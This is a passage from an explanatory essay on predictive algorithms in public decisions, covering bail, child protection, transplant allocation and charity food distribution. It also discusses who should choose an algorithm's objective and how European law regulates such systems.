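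Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to make such exceptions too often. These studies all compare predictions of an outcome that somebody has already chosen, so they can't help the council choose between evictions and hospital visits.

### Bail in New York

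*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison for about 758,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The judges released about 74 per cent of defendants, and 15 per cent of those missed a hearing. The researchers trained a model to predict which defendants would miss a hearing.

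It is hard to compare a model with a judge because nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. The researchers relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80 of a similar 100. The researchers can start with the lenient judges' 90, whose behaviour is on record, and remove the ten that the model rates as riskiest, as if they had been detained. They can then compare the number of missed hearings among the remaining 80 with the number among the strict judges' 80.

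The model did better than the judges. In a wider simulation, it cut missed hearings by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed hearings. These larger figures assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The judges also made mistakes in clear cases, releasing nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants. More than half of those released missed a hearing.

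But a judge with a different objective may look mistaken without being so. Suppose that missing a hearing does 10 units of harm, and that jail does 2 units to a single man and 5 to a mother whose children would go into care. A judge who weighs these harms will jail the man if his risk of missing the hearing is above 0.2, and the mother if her risk is above 0.5. If his risk is 0.3 and hers is 0.4, the judge will jail him and release her. Anyone who counts only missed hearings will conclude that the judge released the wrong person, because her risk was higher.

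To address this problem, the researchers checked that their model would also reduce arrests for violent crime, and that it could do so while narrowing racial gaps in detention. They could not check for harms that the court did not record, such as a lost job. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a later study of New York judges by Ashesh Rambachan. The study found that the choices of at least 20 per cent of the judges could not be explained by any combination of accurate predictions and other priorities. So some judges do predict badly, but the same data can't rule out that the rest had a different objective.

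A written recommendation can also affect judges without improving their predictions. Albright (2024) studied Kentucky judges, who saw an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 50 per cent more common in borderline cases. Judges seem to have felt safer releasing someone when they could point to the recommendation if things went wrong. That fits Porter's account of officials who adopt numbers as a defence. The recommendations may have spared some defendants jail, but they also make it less clear who is responsible for the decision.

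### A randomised trial in child protection

No court used the model in the bail study, but Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool that officials used in one of Colorado's largest counties. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could look up a score for a random selection of families. Like Allegheny's, the score predicted a child's removal from home. Consulting it was optional, but they did so in at least 73 per cent of cases.

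The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm from hospital records, which were not available to the tool or the teams. The table gives visits per 100 children, starting 30 days after the report. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Type of visit | Without the score | With the score | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
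| High priority | 54.3 | 47.4 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | 13.2 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency | 13.7 | 12.1 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | 4.5 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | 1.0 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | 1.0 | −16% | 0.59 |

None of these six results is statistically significant at the 5% level by itself, but all are in the same direction. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the index, and a simple count of the visits gives a weaker result. The score probably prevented some harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

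The evidence about race is weaker, because only about 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. But the smallest group in this comparison had only about two dozen children. Gaps in hospital visits by race, ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to shrink, by 50 to 80 per cent, but chance could explain this. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result because of a software error, which Grimon and Mills corrected.

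The teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the score. Having the score changed which families they chose, but they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. When they had the score, the children they left alone went on to have less serious hospital records, and investigators found injuries on more of the children they visited. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the family's history summed up in a number, teams talked more about who had custody and what had changed recently. They may also have asked whether another visit would help, since many high-scoring families had just had one. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded staff to think about the family's past.

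They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the score, children would probably have done no better than they did when teams used the score freely, and the county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families. So the trial supports giving officials a score while leaving them free to pursue aims the score doesn't cover, but gives no reason to make predicted removal the only aim. When the trial ended, the county made the tool available for all families, and other agencies have since adopted it.

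### Staff who saw the wrong score

Officials can correct a wrong score only if they notice that it is wrong. A fault in Allegheny County's tool made it possible to test whether they do. For some time after the tool's launch, the fault replaced some facts about families with zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores up to December 2017 and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

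Staff investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of families whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose score should have been higher, compared with 15 per cent of the others they visited.

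These results are encouraging, but the recalculated score is an imperfect standard. Some facts, such as who the alleged abuser was, could change after the call, so the recalculated score may partly reflect what investigators found. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the fault did. They also point out that staff could still see the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. People who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

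### The case against predicting individuals' futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reject the whole practice of using machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They call this practice "predictive optimization". Developers promise that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the systems fail by these standards and that technical repairs won't fix this.

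Wang and colleagues imagine an American state that abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses anyone whose predicted risk of an accident is low enough. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so families who can afford it move house. Teenagers who pass think they are safe and drive worse, and those who fail can't find out why. Wang and colleagues believe that most real systems are no better, and that people have just got used to them. They examined eight, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, and found at least circumstantial evidence that seven objections applied to each.

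| Objection | Evidence from New York, Colorado and Allegheny |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Supports it: Colorado's teams did better without investigating more high-scoring children |
| The target differs from what people care about | Supports it: New York's judges may have cared about more than missed hearings |
| The data come from another time or place | Counts against it: Colorado's model learned from reports made in 2010–2014 and still helped in 2020–2022 |
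| Individuals' futures are hard to predict | Mixed: only 48 per cent of children with Colorado's top score were expected to be removed, but New York's judges predicted worse than a model |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Mixed: some gaps seemed to narrow in Colorado, but following the score alone would have widened others |
| People can't effectively challenge a decision | None of the studies tested this |
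| People change their behaviour to get a better score | None of the studies tested this |

The eight cases show that these problems are common, but not how serious they are or whether officials would do better. A judge also predicts individuals' futures, usually less accurately, and the fairness theorems apply to her errors too. The phrase "on its own terms" fits a company that sells automatic, objective decisions better than the Colorado county, which only wanted help for its staff. Wang and colleagues accept that their objections apply less strongly when a score is one factor among several, so the Colorado trial does not refute them.

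Their proposal about the burden of proof is more persuasive. Developers would have to show that a system works and is not harmful before anyone used it, so civil society would not have to keep proving the opposite. Grimon and Mills supplied the kind of evidence this would require, but very few agencies have anything similar. Unaided judgement has rarely passed such a test either. If a council had to justify only the formula, it might keep relying on unaided judgement because it was the older method, even if it worked less well.

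Wang and colleagues also suggest using broad categories instead of prediction, as governments did when they offered Covid vaccines by age. According to Yale Scientific, New York did this for bail in January 2020, when a reform let people arrested for nonviolent crimes go free without bail, whatever their predicted risk. Legislators have amended the law several times since. A category is a written rule that people can check for themselves, but it treats everyone in it alike.

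### Contesting a score in practice

The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita warns of the perils of quantification but also writes that it creates "a framework of contestability". Whether people can use that framework depends partly on what they want to contest. An applicant may say that the city got her rent wrong or that eviction is the wrong thing to predict.

To correct a mistake about herself, a person needs to see her data, understand how it affected her score and find someone who can change the result. Wang and colleagues found that none of the eight systems they examined seemed to provide this adequately. For example, errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants could not correct the data. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing even though its developer kept the formula secret, as long as the score was not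 decisive and judges were warned about its limits. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, and the parents had no effective way to challenge the system. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Secrecy is often a choice rather than a result of complexity. Colorado's tool is a fairly simple formula, and the full list of facts it could use is public, but its designers agreed with the county not to disclose which ones it does use. If the county decides not to investigate a family, the family often never learns that anyone reported them. Complexity may also add little accuracy. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS predicted reoffending about as well as a formula simple enough for an applicant to check by hand, which used only a defendant's age and number of past convictions.

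Appeals also cost money because they take staff time. Suppose the city's model saves ten minutes on each of 1,000 applications, or about 167 hours. If 300 of the 900 people it turns down appeal, and each appeal takes an hour, the appeals take more time than the model saved. This is why Wang and colleagues think proper appeals undercut the promise of efficiency. However, people would also appeal against housing officers' decisions. If 200 would have done so anyway, the model adds only 100 hours of appeals and still saves 67 hours overall.

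Someone who wants to challenge the objective itself needs the data for all 1,000 applicants, or at least a way to rerun the ranking, and the skill to use it. One researcher or tenants' group can do this on behalf of everyone, which takes less work than hundreds of separate appeals. In practice such checks are uncommon, and Coyle notes that governments do surprisingly little systematic monitoring of what their policies achieve. Even if a tenants' group showed that the city's formula passes over 40 elderly people in cold flats, the council could still leave the formula unchanged.

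## Who should choose the objective, and what can be done when people disagree?

If the council keeps its formula after hearing about the 40 people in cold flats, it disagrees with the tenants' group about what counts as need, though they may agree on every fact. Somebody therefore has to have the authority to decide.

Developers often choose the objective by default. They know which outcomes a model can predict, and they are the people most likely to notice that a caseworker's help has lowered a tenant's recorded risk. But they answer to a client, not the applicants. The car-loan team that Passi and Barocas observed chose its objective largely based on what data it could get.

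An agency usually knows its field better and lasts long enough to correct its mistakes. But a housing office that is short of money will be tempted to choose the definition of need that is cheapest to meet.

Legislatures have the best claim to act for everyone. They sometimes choose the objective themselves, as New York's did when it told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. More often they name several aims and let someone else decide how to weigh them. Austria's employment service, for example, must by law be economical and also support people at particular risk of unemployment, but most formulas would satisfy both requirements.

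The people a system scores know things that others don't. The British liver service learned this when patients described years of itching and exhaustion. People being scored also have an interest in the outcome, since many of the city's 1,000 applicants would gain from a definition of need that fit their own case. Taxpayers and future applicants have a stake too.

The council could set the purpose and the budget itself, ask applicants and other residents about the weights, and leave analysts to estimate the risks. It would still owe an explanation to the people whose views it did not adopt.

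### Why being right is not enough

*Political Liberalism* (1993), by John Rawls, gives the best-known argument against leaving the choice to whoever is most likely to get it right. Rawls thought that free people who reason carefully and in good faith will still disagree about how to live, because evidence is often mixed, people weigh the same considerations differently, moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's experiences differ. If he is right, a councillor who puts work above housing need not be ignorant or selfish. Since the state can force people to obey, Rawls wanted it to justify its basic arrangements with reasons that citizens with different views could all reasonably accept. He was writing mainly about constitutions, not housing formulas, but the argument also applies to any public decision that people cannot opt out of.

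In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that designers should look for principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it in. He considers three ways to find such principles: identifying values that many traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society; and combining people's actual views, for example by voting.

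Suppose the city's chief analyst has discovered that 0.63 is the correct weight for eviction risk. Residents have no way to check this, and those who disagree have their own reasons. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone who knows better is entitled to rule. For example, a doctor may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to order him to eat it.

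A fair procedure can also produce a terrible result. A majority could vote every year to put single men last, so most people who hold this view also want rights that no vote can override. People also disagree about procedures, which is a harder problem. If every procedure needed approval from an earlier one, no council could ever start. In practice, a city relies on elections that most residents already accept, and on the losers' chance to win next time. This is less agreement than Rawls hoped for, but it gives the council a stronger claim to choose the objective than an analyst who picks a target variable because the data are available.

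### Asking people what a transplant system should achieve

Gabriel's third route requires finding out what people want. To set the points in the system that allocates donated lungs, officials in the United States asked people which of two patient characteristics should count for more. They are considering a similar system for adult hearts. The current rules sort heart patients into tiers by factors such as urgency, blood type and distance, and within a tier the person who has waited longest comes first.

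Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object that this confuses means with ends. Few people can foresee what an extra point for blood type would do to the number of deaths on the list. The researchers therefore asked about results, in five steps:

1. With help from clinical experts, they chose six results of the whole system, listed in the table below.
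2. They showed each participant pairs of imaginary results. In one pair, the second option meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 55 fewer transplants for patients from poor communities. Participants picked one or said it was too close to call.
3. An algorithm looked for the weights that best fitted each person's answers, assuming that she valued a set of results at w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆. Each x is a result on a scale from 0 to 1, with distance reversed so that more is always better, and the weights add up to 1.
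4. They averaged everyone's weights.
5. They trained a program to allocate hearts so as to make the averaged total as large as possible.

The third step eliminates weights that are inconsistent with a person's choices. Suppose only two results mattered, years of life gained and transplants for poor patients, with weights w and 1 − w. Someone who prefers scores of 0.8 and 0.3 to scores of 0.5 and 0.5 must have a w above 0.4, because otherwise 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) would not exceed 0.5. If she also prefers 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.2, her w must be below 0.75. Each new pair narrows the range. With six weights, people needed about 40 questions on average, and one needed 74.

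The next table gives the average weights, how widely they varied, and the results of the researchers' simulation of American heart allocation from April to December 2019. "Most years gained" is a rule that gives each heart to the patient whose life it is expected to extend most. Hard-to-match patients have blood type O or antibodies against many donors.

| Result | Average weight | Standard deviation | Current rules | Most years gained | New policy |
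|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival of those not transplanted | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
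| Miles each heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The participants disagreed widely about the weights. The standard deviation of the weight given to hard-to-match patients is larger than the average, so a few people must have cared about these patients very much and many hardly at all. But people can disagree about weights and still agree on a decision. The new policy does better than the current rules on everything except distance, so anyone who cares little about distance has reason to prefer it, however they weigh the other five factors.

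The simple rule, which did not depend on asking anybody, raised the weighted total from 0.308 to 0.430, about 92 per cent of the rise that the new policy achieved. The weights mainly affected who got the hearts. Compared with the simple rule, the new policy gained about 0.1 fewer years of life per heart, but it raised the transplant rate by 5.4 points for patients from poor communities and by 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients. All these figures come from a simulation that relies on estimates of how long each patient would have lived with and without a transplant, so a result that more than doubles the years gained deserves some caution.

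The formula is also an imperfect summary of what people think. When Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant ten more questions, her own weights predicted 76 per cent of her answers, or 80 per cent excluding the pairs she found too close to call. Some of the misses are probably due to carelessness. Others may come from views that a weighted sum can't express, such as wanting a guaranteed minimum for poor patients before anything else counts. Language models that read participants' written explanations did no better than the formula, though only 13 people had written any.

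A larger problem is that the researchers recruited from academic communities rather than from waiting lists or donors' families. Of the 26 people who finished, 14 had doctorates and none described themselves as Black. Another 22 quit after an average of about eight questions. The study shows that the method can work, but its weights can't be taken to represent Americans' views. Participants also couldn't add a seventh result, so a patient who thinks the system should count quality of life could only choose between options that ignored it.

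### Letting people's models vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, tried a different method with people who knew its work. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff had chosen the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Choosing a nearby recipient shortens volunteers' drives, but donors tend to be in richer areas, so the nearest recipient is often not the neediest.

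*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations built an algorithm for this choice over about a year. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and recent donations. The researchers used the answers to train a model of that person's judgement. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and those who completed the process chose the version they thought represented them better. There were 23 models in the end.

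When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. If there are m organisations, the one a model ranks first gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2 and the last gets none, and the organisation with the most points overall comes first. On average, the participants gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Because only three staff members took part, each one's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. A member of staff sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final decision.

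Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018, and it spread them much more evenly than the staff had. The median poverty rate in the neighbourhoods that received food rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Because both measures improved at once, part of the gain probably came from the algorithm's ability to search hundreds of organisations, when a busy dispatcher remembers only a few, rather than from anyone's values.

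The project also showed that the way researchers ask can change the answer. One employee favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote general rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared particular cases. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more practical. A man who ran a shelter trusted the rule he had written more than the model trained on his answers because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though the trained model predicted his choices better. Neither was obviously mistaken, so it is not clear that a person's weights always exist before a researcher asks about them.

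Seeing the models also changed what participants thought of each other. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that many did not. One volunteer trusted the charity less once she saw how little weight its staff's models gave to poverty.

The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these recipients usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. This is reasonable for a first trial, but it leaves out the group with the most at stake.

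### When majorities go in a circle

Suppose that three councillors have to choose the city's target variable, and that they rank three candidates as follows.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mona | Eviction | Hospital visits | Job loss |
| Nils | Hospital visits | Job loss | Eviction |
| Olga | Job loss | Eviction | Hospital visits |

Mona and Olga prefer eviction to hospital visits as the objective. Mona and Nils prefer hospital visits to job loss. Nils and Olga prefer job loss to eviction. Whatever the council picks, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. If it votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

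The Borda rule gives each option three points, so they tie. Under this rule, the order of two options can also depend on how people rank a third. If Mona moves hospital visits to third place, job loss has four points and eviction three, so job loss comes out ahead of eviction even though nobody has changed their mind about those two. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some such defect is unavoidable. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, order each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and avoid giving one person all the power.

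So there may be no majority preference until somebody has chosen a voting rule, and a council that says it just followed public opinion may be leaving out its own choice of rule. But the cycle doesn't show that every result is arbitrary or that voting is pointless, since many sets of preferences contain no cycle. A committee of officials deciding without a formula would face the same problem, and might never notice it.

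Cycles also disappear when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to her own favourite, as with the weight on eviction risk. If Mona wants 0.7, Olga 0.6 and Nils 0.3, then 0.6, the median, beats any other weight in a majority vote. Zilberstein and colleagues combined their weights by averaging, which here gives 0.53. With the median, Ana gets the place by 60 to 58. With the average, Ben gets it by about 59 to 57, even though two of the three councillors would put Ana first.

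Averaging has the advantage of taking account of how far Nils is from the others, but it also rewards exaggeration. If Nils claims to want 0, the average drops to 0.43, while the median stays the same. Academics answering a survey have little reason to exaggerate, but patients might if their own place on a list depended on the weights.

Another option is to divide the places instead of the weights. The council could rank applicants separately by each of the three councillors' preferred targets and fill a third of the 100 places from each list. Each councillor then gets part of what they want, much as the British liver service reserves some livers for rarer conditions. This disadvantages people who do fairly well on every list. An applicant who came 40th on all three would not get a place, although any of the councillors would have given her one if they had filled all 100.

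### People who reject the system

All these methods start from a set of options that somebody else has chosen. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on software that assigns pupils to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences in this way may even hold back progress towards distributive justice. In child protection, too, much can depend on which options are offered.

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) asked 12 parents and social workers how a risk model could be fair. The participants slightly preferred equal error rates across groups to the alternatives, but they agreed on little when they compared individual cases. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use such models at all,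 holding seven workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents who had been through the child welfare system. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral.

Many of them objected to the agency more than to the model. Parents described searches of their cupboards and of their children's bodies, and several people feared that a score would only lead to more searches. They proposed giving money directly to families, hiring and training caseworkers better, and using the data to evaluate the agency. One former foster child who now runs a private agency said that if a family has six past cases, the authorities have failed to help it six times. Some wanted to abolish the child protection system.

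No choice of weights can express these views. A parent who wants nobody to rank families gains nothing by moving weight from old jail records to missed school days. A vote could accommodate these views if the ballot included "no model" as an option, but agencies rarely offer it. Stapleton and colleagues could ask whether people wanted a model at all because they worked without an agency, but they admit that agencies therefore have no reason to listen to the answer. Parents and teachers in St Paul, Minnesota, got further by organising to block an algorithm meant to predict which children would end up in the juvenile justice system.

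The workshops do not settle whether agencies should drop their models. The researchers recruited 13 participants through an organisation for affected parents that also trains advocates, and such parents are likely to be more critical than most. Even these participants disagreed. A field director and a project manager in child protection wanted to abolish the system but keep the tools, while one parent wanted to keep the system but abolish the tools. Children have at least as much at stake as parents, yet the study excluded anyone under 18 and included few adults who had grown up in care. If the Colorado trial's finding that a score probably prevented some injuries is correct, those children have a claim to protection that a vote of parents could easily override. Parents' objections are still evidence about harms that hospital records miss, and a reason for an agency to ask whether it should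 have a model before it chooses the weights.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the rules that seem to come closest to governing the choice of objective. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring. Nobody may use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. A city would probably break this rule if it moved applicants down its housing list because of overdue library books, but it would not break it by choosing to predict evictions instead of hospital visits. A ranking by predicted earnings is harder to classify, and a court would have to decide whether the resulting treatment was unjustified.

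The Act also sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing. Providers must manage risks, check their data and make human oversight possible. They must also state what their data are supposed to measure, and record in their technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise. These duties address the objective only by requiring providers to document it. The documentation is for regulators, so applicants may never see it, and regulators have no general power to make a provider define need differently.

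These duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months for most such systems, to 2 December 2027, without changing the requirements on risk, data and oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the whole law is expected to be in effect in 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mostly just delay its requirements.

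Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects if a machine alone makes it. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a contract or consent allows such a decision, the person can still demand human review and contest the decision. An office can avoid most of these requirements by having an official make the final decision, as the Austrian employment service successfully argued. The right also covers only who decides and how, and not the objective the system uses. If an official approves the top 100 names on a list ranked by eviction risk, people are still selected by eviction risk.

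Human rights law led to the best-known defeat of a public scoring system in Europe. System Risk Indication (SyRI) let Dutch authorities combine work, tax, benefits, housing and other records to flag possible fraudsters for investigation. They used it in poor neighbourhoods and kept the risk model secret. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court could not accept such a large intrusion from a system that was so hard to examine and verify. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

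But the court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and it did not ask why the authorities searched only for overpayments. It might have allowed a more transparent version of SyRI with the same objective. Rotterdam went on scoring people on welfare for another year.

American restrictions on QALYs go further in one respect, because they rule out one way of counting benefit for certain purposes, but they don't specify what officials should use instead.
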